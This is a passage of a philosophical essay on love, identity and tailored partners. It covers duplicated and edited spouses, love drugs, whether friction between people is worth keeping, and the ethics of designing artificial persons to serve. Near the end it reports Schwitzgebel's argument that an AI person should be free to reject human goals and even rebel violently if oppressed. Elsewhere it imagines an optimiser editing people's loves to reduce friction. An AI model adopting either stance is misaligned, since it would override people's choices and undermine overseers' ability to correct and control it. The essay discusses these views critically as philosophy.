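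According to Allan (2017), in *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment*, four of the 22 strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object. The other 18 agreed, but 13 of them rejected the duplicate, so 17 of the 22 (77%) insisted on the original. The children with ordinary favourite toys all allowed the copying, and almost two thirds of them chose to keep the copy. This comparison matters because adults often prefer whatever they already own, as the experiment with mugs and chocolate bars found, and a general preference like that would have made the second group keep their own toys too.

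In another test, described in the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, six-year-olds thought a silver goblet and its duplicate were worth the same. But when the researchers said that a goblet had belonged to the Queen, the children valued it above any copy.

Hood and Bloom concluded that young children form attachments to individuals regardless of any properties the children can perceive. But the children may not have believed that the copies were perfect. According to the university's account, they thought the object had an invisible essence that no machine could reproduce. If so, they rejected the copy because they thought it lacked something, and someone who loves a person purely for their qualities could reject a copy for the same reason.

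A later experiment, *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), gives some support to this explanation. This time the machine appeared to duplicate a live hamster. Scientific American reports that most children thought the second hamster had the same physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half doubted that it had the first one's memories. About 70% doubted this when the researchers had introduced the first hamster by name, as Dax.

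Attitudes to originals also vary between cultures. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) found in *Individualism and the Extended-Self* that Americans valued authentic objects linked to a particular person, such as a sweater or an artwork, more than Indians did, while the two groups placed equal value on a genuine dinosaur bone or moon rock. This difference concerns objects, so it doesn't show that Indians would be more willing than Americans to accept a duplicate of their spouse.

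### Particular qualities and deep change

If love rested only on shared history, Martin would have nothing to regret when the system edited Clare, because their twelve years together would still have happened. In *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* (2026), Errol Lord argues that a good theory of love must meet two demands, and illustrates them with a couple called Italo and Ifrah.

When Ifrah and Italo are young, they find each other completely compelling. Ifrah would be annoyed to learn that Italo's love was justified only by her being a person, since her romantic rival is a person too. So romantic love should respond to the beloved's particular qualities, a requirement Lord calls the Romantic Constraint. Years later Ifrah has hardly changed, but Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless, partly out of boredom and partly because some of his capacities are declining. Ifrah's love may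 fade, but it would be monstrous to tell her that she was no longer permitted to love him. So whatever makes a person lovable should survive radical change, a requirement Lord calls the Stability Constraint.

Qualities seem to meet only the first demand, and bare personhood only the second. Lord tries to meet both by comparing dignity to the colour red. Every red thing is some exact shade of red, and two red things may have no shade in common. Similarly, Lord thinks everyone has dignity, but each person has it in a particular way. Ifrah's way includes her sharp wit and her integrity, and someone else's could include their way of walking. These features help make up a person's perspective on the world, and they need not be virtues. Italo can therefore love Ifrah for what is particular to her. When Italo changes, he still has dignity, though in a different way, so Ifrah still has something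 to love in him.

Lord applies this to a rival called Becca, who has a sharper wit and more integrity than Ifrah. A Holbein portrait and a Renoir garden scene are both graceful, but loving the grace of one doesn't commit anyone to loving the other, even if the other is more graceful. This argument applies to Becca but not to an exact copy of Ifrah, and Lord allows that it might be possible to duplicate someone's particular way of having dignity.

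So Lord also needs the relationship, but gives it a different role than Kolodny does. If people were lovable only because of their relationships, an orphaned hermit would be unlovable, and so would Nora on her island. Lord therefore holds that a relationship strengthens reasons that already exist. You have more reason to see a good exhibition on its last day, but the last day is no reason to see a bad one. Similarly, Ifrah's qualities give everyone some reason to love her, and Italo's relationship with her strengthens that reason so much that he is required to love her.

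Suppose, for illustration, that Ifrah's qualities have a weight of 10 and Becca's a weight of 12. If the relationship triples the weight of Ifrah's, Italo has reasons of weight 30 for Ifrah and 12 for Becca. The problem is that a system could create someone whose qualities weighed 31. Lord's better answer is that relationships also affect what the reasons are reasons to do. While Italo is in a monogamous relationship with Ifrah, Becca's qualities are a reason to appreciate her but not to devote his life to her. This limit holds however witty the newcomer is, unless the system has first ended the relationship.

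Lord does not discuss editing, but the theory has consequences for it. If a system replaces Clare's taste for contradiction with a liking for agreement, she is as lovable as before, so Martin has no reason to stop loving her. But if he loved the way she argued, he has lost something, as an admirer of the Holbein would if a restorer repainted it as an equally graceful Renoir. The Kantian theories could not easily account for this loss, because Clare's ability to reason was intact. Still, a loss to Martin isn't always a wrong to him, since he would lose the same thing if Clare grew tired of arguing.

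It is less clear that Lord's solution gives Ifrah a reason she would recognise. Italo's particular way of having dignity now includes his secrecy and irritability. Lord replies that a whole can be valuable even when some of its parts are not, and suggests asking whether anything about a person would make a mother's love for him intelligible. Perhaps something about Italo would, but if someone asked Ifrah why she stayed, she might well talk about the life they had shared and what he used to be like, which is closer to Grau's answer.

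Amélie Rorty thought philosophers valued constancy too highly. Shakespeare wrote in Sonnet 116 that love is not love if it alters when it finds alteration. Rorty reversed the line in the subtitle of her 1986 essay "The Historicity of Psychological Attitudes": "Love Is Not Love Which Alters Not When It Alteration Finds". She describes a love that is "dynamically permeable". The lover sees the other person truthfully and changes as a result, then sees them in a new way and changes again. If Martin went on bracing himself for arguments that never came, his love for the edited Clare would be constant only because he had failed to notice her. The love Rorty describes is not guaranteed to last, because two people may change in ways that end it.

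Grau objects that Rorty mistakes a question about irreplaceability for one about constancy. Constancy is about whether love lasts as a person's qualities change, while irreplaceability is about whether someone else with the same qualities could take that person's place. Martin's love could adapt to every change in Clare and still not transfer to her copy.

Rorty's picture does show that taking people as they are can't mean never changing them. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, whom Bagley discusses, argue that close friends characteristically shape each other's outlook. Someone may come to love ballet because a friend loves it, rather than because it has good reviews. Clare may become less argumentative after twelve years with Martin, and he may learn to enjoy an argument. Each has responded to the other, and either could have resisted. When a system edits Clare to fit Martin, she changes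 without responding to him, and he doesn't have to change at all.

### When an edit leaves someone else

If an edit changed Clare deeply enough, she might no longer be there to love. Editing her would then be a way of replacing her, and she would need the same protection as Nora.

Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, made an argument of this kind to parents in the essay "Don't Mourn for Us" (1993). Sinclair wrote that autism affects every sensation, thought and feeling, and is not a shell with a normal child trapped inside. Nobody could remove it and leave the same person, so parents who wish their child were not autistic are, on Sinclair's account, wishing that this child did not exist and that they had a different one. Autistic people hear in such wishes the hope that "strangers you can love will move in behind our faces". Sinclair accepted that the parents' grief is real, but said that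 it is for a child they expected and never had. Sinclair asked them to grieve elsewhere, because the child they do have is alive and needs them.

This may be too strong as a claim about identity. A child who learns to speak, or who stops finding supermarkets painfully loud, has changed in ways that affect most of the day, but nobody thinks the child is gone. Some autistic people would welcome a cure.

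A more modest version of Sinclair's argument is convincing. Parents can want, for the sake of the child they have, the noise to stop hurting. But if they wish away everything distinctive about how the child perceives and thinks, it is hard to see what is left of this child for them to wish well, even if, strictly speaking, the same person would survive the change.

Families of people with dementia live with deep changes in someone they love. In "Neurodegeneration and Identity" (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia often affects conduct, and can make a considerate person callous. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly impairs movement. The relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest disruption of identity. Changes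 in moral traits best predicted whether relatives felt that the patient was no longer the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

"The Essential Moral Self" (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported five experiments in which people judged which parts of the mind were most essential to a person's identity. Moral traits again came first, although memories, especially personal and emotional ones, also mattered a good deal. By these standards, Clare would still be the same person if she lost her taste for contradiction, but perhaps not if she lost her honesty.

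In the survey, relatives who perceived a greater change in the patient's identity also reported that their relationship had deteriorated more. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the perceived change led to the deterioration. But the same relative supplied both ratings, and someone whose relationship has deteriorated may be more willing to say that the patient has become a stranger.

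Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised a more basic objection in 2018. People who say that someone is "not the same person" may just mean that he has changed a great deal. A woman can say this of her husband and still visit him every afternoon, and be appalled if the nursing home offered her a different patient instead. The studies seem to measure how much someone has changed in ways that matter to others, not whether he still exists.

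The direction of a change also affects whether people think the original person is still there. Kevin Tobia tested this in "Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect" (2015), named after a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The two changes were equally large, but participants were more inclined to say that the original man was gone when he had become worse.

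One explanation is that people tend to assume that everyone has a "true self" and that it is good, as Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found. People therefore see improvement as someone's real character emerging and decline as its loss.

This makes relatives unreliable at detecting when an optimiser has changed someone. A system that edits people to reduce friction will presumably make most of them calmer, kinder and easier to live with. If Clare woke up more patient and more generous, Martin might say that she was more herself than ever, even if the system had changed her as much as frontotemporal dementia changes some patients.

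### Drugs for love

A system could also leave both people's characters alone and alter only the bond between them. Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue in *Love Drugs* (2020) that couples should sometimes be free to do this themselves, with drugs taken alongside counselling. Some marriages fail although both partners want them to last, and children can suffer as a result. Love is biological as well as psychological and social, and couples already try to influence it with candlelit dinners and therapy. Common medicines may influence it too, since some antidepressants can dull desire and emotion. Earp and Savulescu want researchers to study how drugs affect relationships, not only individual patients.

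The evidence that any drug can strengthen love is weak, and none of it shows that a drug can make someone love, or stop loving, a chosen person. Researchers have prevented prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, from bonding by blocking receptors for oxytocin or dopamine. In a 2009 experiment, 47 couples used a nasal spray and then discussed a subject they disagreed about. Those who received oxytocin showed a higher ratio of positive to negative behaviour than those who received a placebo, but later researchers have struggled to reproduce many findings about oxytocin sprays. Some American therapists gave couples MDMA (ecstasy) before the United States banned it in 1985. A pilot trial published in 2020 combined MDMA with couples therapy for post-traumatic stress, but it included only six couples and had no control group.

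Sven Nyholm argued in 2015 that such a drug would spoil what people want from love, which is a partner whose attachment comes from the partner's own disposition towards them rather than from a pill. Hichem Naar replied that realistic love drugs would act only indirectly, by helping with the conditions in which love grows, such as being able to talk without fear.

Lord's account of love can help distinguish these cases. Lord holds that love begins with an appreciative awareness of someone's value, which is a kind of perception. Nobody can sustain this awareness all day, so most love consists of standing care for the person. This care counts as love only if it came from such an awareness, just as a belief about the colour of your kitchen table counts as perceptual only if it came from seeing the table. If a drug lowered Martin's defences and he then saw what was good in Clare, his care for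 her would be love. If a system installed devotion to Tess before he had met her, he would look after her tenderly without loving her, and she might reasonably feel cheated if she found out. A drug that sustained his old devotion to Clare would be an intermediate case, because his care began with an awareness of her value but now continues because of the drug.

Drugs could also weaken love. In a 2013 paper about "chemical breakups", Earp, Savulescu and two colleagues considered cases such as someone who can't stop loving a violent partner. They would allow such a drug if the love was clearly harmful and had to end one way or another, the person wanted to use the drug, the drug would help them pursue their higher goals despite their immediate feelings, and other ways of getting over the attachment seemed unlikely to work. This is compatible with Kolodny's view that a relationship is a reason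 for love only if it is worth valuing. On that view, a woman who stops loving a man who beats her isn't ignoring a reason to love him.

People who disapprove of someone else's love could use the same drug. Earp, Anders Sandberg and Savulescu warned of this in "Brave New Love" (2014), which considers high-tech "conversion therapies" for changing people's sexual orientation. Existing conversion therapies don't work and often do harm, so critics can oppose them without asking whether a safe and effective treatment would be acceptable. Earp and colleagues think biotechnology might one day make that question unavoidable, and they call for legal and procedural safeguards, especially for children, whose parents could choose the treatment for them.

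An appeal to authenticity would be a weak safeguard. Newman, Bloom and Knobe also asked people about a man whose attraction to other men conflicted with his beliefs. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to regard the attraction as part of his true self. A system that relied on local opinion about his true self might therefore preserve or remove the attraction depending on where he lived.

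An optimiser might not take authenticity into account. Suppose a young man is in love with another man, and his parents and four grandparents are miserable about it. Making the six relatives content with his relationship would take six edits, while making him want a wife would take one, or two if the system also had to relieve his boyfriend's grief. The plan with fewer edits changes the couple because they are outnumbered. The young man might even ask for the edit, though his consent counts for little if he gives it for fear of losing his family. Yet the relatives' misery rests on a judgement about him, which they could revise by looking at him again, as M did with her son's wife.

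## Is friction between people worth keeping?

M came to like her son's wife by looking at her again, which took honesty and some humility. A system could have spared her that effort by supplying a daughter-in-law she liked from the start. Some writers think people would lose something important if nobody had to make such an effort. This may be easier to believe for people whose relationships are going well.

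### The most complicated thing people do

Yudkowsky made the case in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), the companion essay to his story about Stephen and Helen. The essay starts from a remark in an online chat that a volcano lair with "catgirls" would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses the word for romantic partners who have no consciousness. He agrees that this future would be more fun than many famous utopias and objects only to the partners.

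He first claims that love may be the most complex thing people do. It involves other people's brains, which are the most complicated things around, and it combines elements of being kind to family, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies. Lovers are also entangled through sympathy, since each winces when the other does. He then claims that a partner without a mind would offer the pleasure of romance without any of this, turning a two-player game into a single-player one. The most complex enjoyment available to people would then be simpler than it is now. He thinks a life simplified in this way is worse, and that losing even one major value could leave human existence sterile.

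Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave men and women conflicting interests, so that most men are not what most women would prefer, and vice versa. But he thinks giving each sex its own ideal partners would be running away from the problem. He is willing to bet that a few psychological nudges to both sexes could solve 90% of the needlessly frustrating aspects of relationships for large parts of the population, and people would still love someone who wasn't tailored to them.

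Yudkowsky wants to remove most of the frustration between people but keep its source, which is that they are not made for one another. His nudges would still be edits to people, and perhaps not small ones. If A wants seven evenings a week together and B wants three, their average score falls 2 points short of the maximum because their wishes are four evenings apart. To remove 90% of that shortfall, a system would have to bring their wishes within 0.4 of an evening, so that A wanted 5.2 and B wanted 4.8. They would then be very nearly tailored to each other. Yudkowsky could reply that only some of their frustration is needless, but someone would have to decide which part. One reader asked what would happen to people who refused the nudges. Another complained that Yudkowsky seemed to accept changes to people's brains only for ends he approved of.

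He would like humankind to stay together for the time being, but he also concedes that he can't argue this wish should bind people who don't share it.

### Could a tailored partner be difficult?

Complexity is probably not valuable in itself. A bitter custody dispute is more complex than most happy marriages, and nobody would prefer it for that reason. Yudkowsky is writing about complex fun, but much of its appeal may come from the fun. When a reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* asked what was so bad about sterile simplicity, another answered that "sterile" here means barren, so a simpler life would contain fewer things of value. This is a better version of the claim because complexity is now a sign of other goods, such as knowing someone well and being known in return. A defence of complexity then has to show that those goods are valuable.

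Readers also doubted that romance is the most complex part of life. One ranked parenting and politics above it. Another said that the causes of quarrels at home were never mysterious, but that friends and colleagues were often baffling. If either is right, replacing romantic partners would not change the most complex part of life.

A reader made a related complaint, that the companion story ignores every relationship except romance, and wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. Someone else suggested the AI would answer that Stephen wouldn't miss those friends if he had never met them. But he has met them, and on Cohen's view that gives him a reason to keep them. The complaint makes the AI's plan look worse than Yudkowsky's argument does, because the plan also ends friendships and working partnerships that had no romantic mismatch to solve.

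A more serious problem for Yudkowsky is that a tailored partner need not be easy to live with. A chess computer plays to win although it isn't conscious, and the world's best player might reasonably find it a more interesting opponent than any human. A designer could likewise give a companion strong opinions and high standards. The reader who raised this objection added that the best possible partner might be quite unlike any human, so people could miss out on a great deal if they insisted on human partners.

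Yudkowsky replied that anyone who sympathises with such a companion is either deceiving himself about a person who doesn't exist or changing what he values, and that anyone who doesn't sympathise is missing out on what human lovers have. This is a good reply if the companion has no feelings, but it depends on whether the companion is conscious, not on how complex it is. It therefore doesn't apply to the woman in Stephen's cell, who is conscious and may wince as sincerely as Helen does.

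People without partners have a different objection. A reader asked which was worse for people who can't find a mate, a lover without consciousness or involuntary celibacy. Someone answered that both were pretty bad, and was told that only a person with decent prospects would find the difference so small. A and B put up with friction in return for each other's company. A man whom nobody wants to live with gets no such company, so if humanity benefits from his refusing an artificial partner, he is making a sacrifice for others. Readers suggested that AI could act as his matchmaker or dating adviser instead. This might help him, but Yudkowsky's own point about the sexes limits how far it could help everyone. Each person may have an ideal match somewhere, but other people are competing for that match.

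### Growth, independence and friction for its own sake

Someone who defends friction may mean that it helps people grow, that it shows that the other person is independent, or that it is good in itself. If people could have the benefits of friction without the friction, helping people grow would no longer be a reason to keep it, but its being good in itself still would be.

If friction is worth keeping because it helps people grow, it is worth keeping only while nothing else works as well. Suppose that friction with Clare, whom Martin lives with, has spoiled some of his dinners but made him more patient. If a month with a good teacher would have made him equally patient without spoiling any dinners, then his growth is no reason to prefer the friction.

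The claim that friction is good in itself is hard to believe, though showing that its benefits are available elsewhere doesn't refute it. If two couples were equally patient, honest and independent, but one also had a quarrel every Sunday that taught them nothing, hardly anyone would envy them the quarrel. Yudkowsky himself guesses that gay and lesbian couples are happier with their relationships on average than heterosexual couples, and he doesn't suggest that this makes their love less valuable.

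One reader came closer to defending friction by saying that couples who overcome their differences gain the satisfaction of having solved a hard problem, as well as their happiness. People do have to fall out before they can be reconciled. But that is no more a reason to want friction than the courage firefighters show is a reason to start fires.

The claim about independence holds if it values independence itself rather than friction. Friction is an unreliable sign of independence, because two independent people may agree about nearly everything, and a designer could build a companion that objects on a schedule. When Clare praises Martin's plan for the garden, he learns something from her praise because she might have called the plan ugly. He can't have such praise and also a guarantee that she will never disappoint him. People can therefore have this benefit with little actual friction,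 but only if friction remains possible. That is a reason to refuse a system that would rule friction out, though Martin and Clare needn't regret the quarrels they manage to avoid by themselves.

Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, defends something similar with an invented case. Brad, a lonely novelist, pays five million dollars for Amer, an AI companion who has real emotions and is devoted to him alone. Amer teases him about growing conservative, debates politics with him, gets frustrated and apologises. After twenty years, he hasn't tired of her. Despite this friction, Cheong denies that the relationship is love, because a company built Amer from Brad's personality profile and she can't leave him. Cheong cites the philosopher Alain Badiou, who holds that love is built from difference and always risks failure.

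The ability to leave seems too strict a test for love in general, since parents love a newborn who can't leave them. Cheong's case against Amer is stronger when it concerns where her wishes come from. If she argues about politics because Brad enjoys an argument, her disagreement is another way of pleasing him.

People can also mistake obscurity for independence. Cheong describes a documentary about a Chinese woman who fell in love with a chatbot because she found it hard to understand, like the people she usually fell for. Her puzzlement was real, but it didn't show that the chatbot had a person's independence, since things without minds, such as the weather, can also be hard to understand.

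### When couples try to change each other

Whether friction helps people grow is partly a question of fact. Psychologists have studied couples in which one partner tries to change the other, but these studies compare ways of handling a mismatch rather than comparing couples who have a mismatch with couples who don't.

*Regulation processes in intimate relationships* (2006), by Nickola Overall, Garth Fletcher and Jeffry Simpson, covered 200 people in relationships and another 62 couples. The more a partner fell short of someone's ideals, the more that person tried to change them. When people tried harder to change their partners, both partners tended to report lower relationship quality, partly because the partners they were trying to change felt less valued. Low relationship quality could also lead to these attempts, since unhappy people have more they want to change.

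The same researchers and Chris Sibley then studied how people try to change their partners. For *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (2009), they videotaped 61 couples trying to change each other and collected ratings every three months for a year to see what had changed.

| Approach | How successful it seemed just afterwards | Change over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and positive, such as giving reasons and proposing solutions | Relatively unsuccessful | More change, according to the partners under pressure and to women who had asked for it |
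| Direct and negative, such as criticising and demanding | Relatively unsuccessful | More change, according to the partners under pressure |
| Soft, such as joking and playing the problem down | More successful | No link with later change |

An optimiser that scored a couple's satisfaction at the end of the evening would therefore favour the soft approach, much as people in the flattery experiments gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. If it scored their satisfaction a year later, it might recommend the awkward conversation. So the study supports tolerating some friction, but only as a means to later satisfaction, and an optimiser that measured satisfaction over a long enough period could recommend the same.

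Getting someone to change isn't the same as helping them grow, and it may not make either partner happier. Hira and Overall (2011), in *Improving intimate relationships*, found that among 160 people, those who focused on changing their partner reported less improvement and thought worse of the relationship. Working on themselves did not improve their view of it. But *The roles of self-regulation and partner regulation on romantic relationship quality* found that among 114 Australian couples, people who managed their own behaviour well had better relationships, as did their partners. Constructive attempts to manage the partner were unrelated to relationship quality.

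*Gratitude promotes autonomous motivation and successful partner regulation* (Sisson et al., 2024) suggests why pressure to change often fails. A request to change can cause intense distress and make people feel that they are failing their partner. They may try at first to relieve the distress, but that motive is unlikely to sustain their effort.

People seem to do better when a partner helps them towards their own ideals. Psychologists call this the Michelangelo phenomenon, because Michelangelo described sculpting as releasing a figure already in the stone. *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (Drigotas and colleagues, 1999) reports four studies that found a strong association between having a partner who treats one as the person one wants to be and becoming more like that person. These couples also got on better and were more stable.

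*The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009) describes a study in which researchers videotaped married people discussing a personal goal with their spouse. Four months later, those whose spouses had been more encouraging were more likely to have reached the goal. But when people press their own ideals on a partner, both the partner's well-being and the couple's tend to be lower. If Clare wants to become a confident public speaker, Martin can help by listening to her practise. If he coaches her to be serene because he wants to be serene himself, he probably won't do her much good.

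*Helping Each Other Grow* (Overall, Fletcher and Simpson, 2010) followed 47 couples for a year and found that comfort and practical help from a partner were more useful than criticism, and that more useful help predicted more self-improvement. The paper also notes that good intentions are only loosely connected to results. In earlier studies, the correlation between a partner's supportive behaviour and how supported the other person felt ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 and averaged 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that either measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

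These studies mostly observed existing couples, so perhaps people who are already happy together both encourage each other more and achieve more. Still, the results support encouragement as a source of growth more than they support mismatch.

*The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) reports that people get more help becoming who they want to be from partners who already have the qualities they are aiming for. Someone who wanted to sell tailored partners could even cite this finding, since a system could build Clare a companion who had those qualities, understood her present weaknesses and never pressed any other ideal on her.

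But such a companion might not give Clare a new ideal. The research on Michelangelo's method measures progress towards goals that people already have. Clare may come to care about birds only because Martin kept talking about them at dinner, which annoyed her at first. A system could also introduce new interests, but if it chose them by how much she would enjoy that evening's conversation, it would probably leave out birds.

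### Needing other people

Cheong also argues that artificial partners would weaken ties beyond the couple. Following the historian Stephanie Coontz, Cheong holds that marriage's most important historical function was to link families. In-laws share holidays, help during illness and may notice when one partner mistreats the other. Amer has no family, so Brad's life with her replaces human networks without introducing him to new ones.

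This may be too pessimistic about the loneliest people. In Cheong's story, Brad cut off his parents and brother long before he bought Amer, so she didn't cause the estrangement. After long conversations with her, he adopted his orphaned nephew. The story is fiction, so it can't show what companions would usually do, and the trials of real companions and assistants found only small effects or none.

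The argument is stronger for whole groups, because each person who withdraws affects the others. Suppose ten neighbours meet every evening. Six are sociable and get 1 point for each of the others there, so they score 9 each. Four are shy and get half a point per person, so they score 4.5 each. The total is 72. A company then offers artificial companions that give anyone who stays at home 6 points an evening. The four shy neighbours accept and gain 1.5 points each. Each sociable neighbour now has only five others to meet and scores 5, so the sociable neighbours stay at home too. Everyone ends up with 6 points, and the total has fallen to 60.

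Nobody chose foolishly, and the system altered no one, but the six sociable neighbours have lost evenings they would have preferred. An optimiser that looked ahead might therefore withhold the companions. The four shy neighbours would then give up 1.5 points every evening to keep the others company, which is what the lonely readers complained about. Yudkowsky's concession matters here because he has no argument that would oblige the four to keep turning up.

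The result also depends on how good the companions are. If each gave 10 points, everyone would gain by staying at home, and the total would rise to 100. Anyone who still objected would have to think that needing and being needed by other people has a value the score doesn't include, which is a plausible view.

People who stop depending on their neighbours still depend on others. Cheong points out that the company behind Amer could change her personality with an update, and that the more attached Brad is, the harder it would be for him to leave. Something similar has already happened to a ChatGPT user who had considered a chatbot a husband for ten months. It rejected the user's declaration of love for the first time, apparently because OpenAI had altered the model, and the user couldn't stop crying. A human husband might also have said no, but the user could have asked him what had changed.

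## May new persons be made to fit someone's preferences?

The system that took Clare away made Tess to be a better match for Martin, much as Yudkowsky's AI made the woman in Stephen's cell. So Tess may have a complaint of her own, whatever Martin and Clare think of the exchange.

Whether she has one depends largely on whether she has experiences. If she has none, nobody hears Martin when he tells her about his day, and nobody receives his affection. If she has them and can reason and plan as he can, she is a person designed for another person's use. A dog is in between. It has feelings but is not a person, and most owners feel no guilt that breeders shaped dogs for human company. But if Tess had a dog's mind, she could not talk to Martin about a novel, so she would be a poor substitute for a wife.

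### People who love laundry

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends making people for use, provided they truly want the work. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build a person to almost any specification, out of flesh or metal, at the push of a button. Some buttons combine a couple's DNA to produce an ordinary baby. Others produce people who dislike tobacco, love mathematics, or enjoy nothing more than making others happy. The most controversial buttons produce people who get as much pleasure from clean, folded laundry as humans get from a good meal.

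Petersen can't find a button at which pressing becomes wrong. Natural selection might one day have produced people with any of these tastes, and the machine's version could match an evolved person molecule for molecule. If the evolved person would be free, Petersen thinks the designed one must be free too. The defence of making a launderer rests on four claims:

- The desires are the launderer's own. Everyone starts life with desires they did not choose, such as hunger. People can sometimes reason themselves out of acting on them, as Gandhi did when he fasted, and the launderer could do the same.
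- The launderer has a good life. Someone who loves laundry and has plenty of it is doing well, even if other people would be bored.
- Making the launderer harms nobody. She did not exist before she had these desires, and if the machine had made a sculptor instead, the sculptor would have been somebody else.
- Adding a good life to the world is permissible if it harms nobody, even when a better life was possible. Otherwise, only the parents with the best prospects could have children.

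The claim about harm is the counterpart of Nebel's view that Iris gained nothing by coming into existence. Petersen also answers the Kantian objection that the owner of the dirty clothes uses the launderer merely as a means. Petersen argues that the launderer is pursuing a goal of her own when she washes them, as a paid bus driver is when he drives.

Petersen sets some limits on designing people. Nobody should design a person who will predictably be miserable or crave dangerous work. If someone designed to enjoy laundry loses interest in it, nobody may force her to continue. And if people stopped wearing clothes, they would owe her clothes dirtied just so she could wash them.

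This last duty creates a problem for Tess. Suppose she wants Martin as much as the launderer wants laundry. A maker can always find more dirty clothes, but nobody can promise Tess that Martin will love her, and he may prefer to wait for Clare. The system could remove this risk by editing Martin, but that would wrong him. It could instead give Tess plenty of other things to live for, but then she might lose interest in him. Petersen (2016) argues in *Is it good for them too?* that designing a robot to serve people sexually might be very good for the robot. This is more plausible for a robot content with many partners than for one whose happiness depends on a particular man.

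### Happy servants and their makers

In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023), Chomanski finds the argument that the launderer suffers no harm quite convincing, but still thinks making her may well be immoral. Chomanski's own objection, from 2019, is that a programmer who installs an overwhelming desire to serve assumes that another person's career is the programmer's to choose. Chomanski calls this manipulativeness, a vice in Aristotle's sense, which is being too ready to steer other people. The servant may still be happy and even autonomous, so Chomanski denies only Petersen's last claim, that adding a good life is permissible if it harms nobody.

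This objection applies better to a human programmer than to an optimiser, which may have no character to criticise. If it has none, the vice would belong to the people who told the system to make companions.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza focus instead on the servant. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in a 2021 novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. Klara's makers designed her to care above all about the girl she looks after. At the end of the novel she is in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks she lacks self-respect, because she doesn't recognise that she matters as much as the girl does. Her makers, not Klara, are gravely at fault for this.

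One of Schwitzgebel's arguments for the importance of self-respect starts from the respect we owe others. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and think each of them deserves respect. It would be strange to withdraw that respect from one passenger when you realise that passenger is you. If this is right, Klara's life lacks something important however happy she is, so Schwitzgebel and Garza deny that a contented servant must have a good life.

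Schwitzgebel and Garza also question whether such a servant's desires are fully its own. In a 2020 paper, they imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive joyfully into the Sun for the sake of science. A second probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the same death. They think the second probe chose more autonomously. They propose that any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

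That proposal puts everyone else at risk, because an AI with this freedom might reject human goals. Schwitzgebel thinks it should be ready to rebel, even violently, if people oppress it badly enough. He takes the risk from powerful AI seriously and advises anyone who wants a reliably obedient system to build one that is not a person. An exception might be justified if an obedient artificial person were the only means of saving humanity, but it would not cover a system that makes companions to spare people some frustration.

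In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (1991) begins with a submissive housewife. Something seems morally wrong with her attitude, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is unclear who could complain. Hill suggests that people may have duties to themselves, including a duty not to be servile. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) says that one way to lack self-respect is to fail to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either because one doesn't know about them or values them too little.

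Hill was writing about human beings rather than designed persons, but his account conflicts with Petersen's claim that someone who loves her work and has plenty of it must be doing well. On Hill's account, though, a launderer would not be servile if she knew she was anyone's equal, would protest if people cheated her, and simply loved clean sheets. Schwitzgebel describes a custodian who has cleaned up after students at the University of California, Riverside, since the 1980s. The man enjoys his small part in the university's work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in this life, or in a robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons.

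### Desires that depend on someone else's

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that a willing servant's desires are not its own in the way autonomy requires. Bales imagines an AI as intelligent as a human being that wants only to serve, enjoys serving and could leave at any time. Everything it wants depends on what somebody else wants. It wants to vacuum, for example, because someone wants a clean room. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of Robo-Jeeves, a perfect butler who has to adopt even his employer's irrational preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.

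Bales also objects to how the servant came to have its desires. Unlike Beth, the academic whose dean had her brainwashed, the servant had no earlier values to erase. But Bales thinks autonomy depends partly on how people relate to one another, so making someone as a tool can impair their autonomy even if nobody overwrites anything. Nobody chooses their starting desires, and Bales considers it harmless in itself to get them from an outside source. The objection is to a maker instilling them because it wanted a subordinate, which natural selection can't do because it has no purposes.

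It follows that of two molecule-for-molecule identical launderers, one might be autonomous and the other not. Petersen finds this hard to accept. It is less odd if autonomy is partly a social relation, since one of two identical bicycles can be stolen property. However, being stolen doesn't change how a bicycle rides, and autonomy seemed to matter because it affects how someone lives. If both launderers can reason and change their minds equally well, the difference in their origins seems to matter more for judging the maker than for judging the designed launderer's life.

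Bales also rejects the principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. For example, a husband can act wrongly by changing his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if she is no worse off. Bales adds the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer existing as a slave to not existing, but the couple plainly act wrongly.

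A defender of Petersen could answer that the couple wrong the child when they sell it, and by then it exists and has rights, whereas nobody sells or coerces the launderer. Bales replies with the philosopher Doran Smolkin's view that we wrong people if we create them without one of the central goods of a flourishing life. Autonomy is one of these goods, so the reply succeeds only if the willing servant lacks it.

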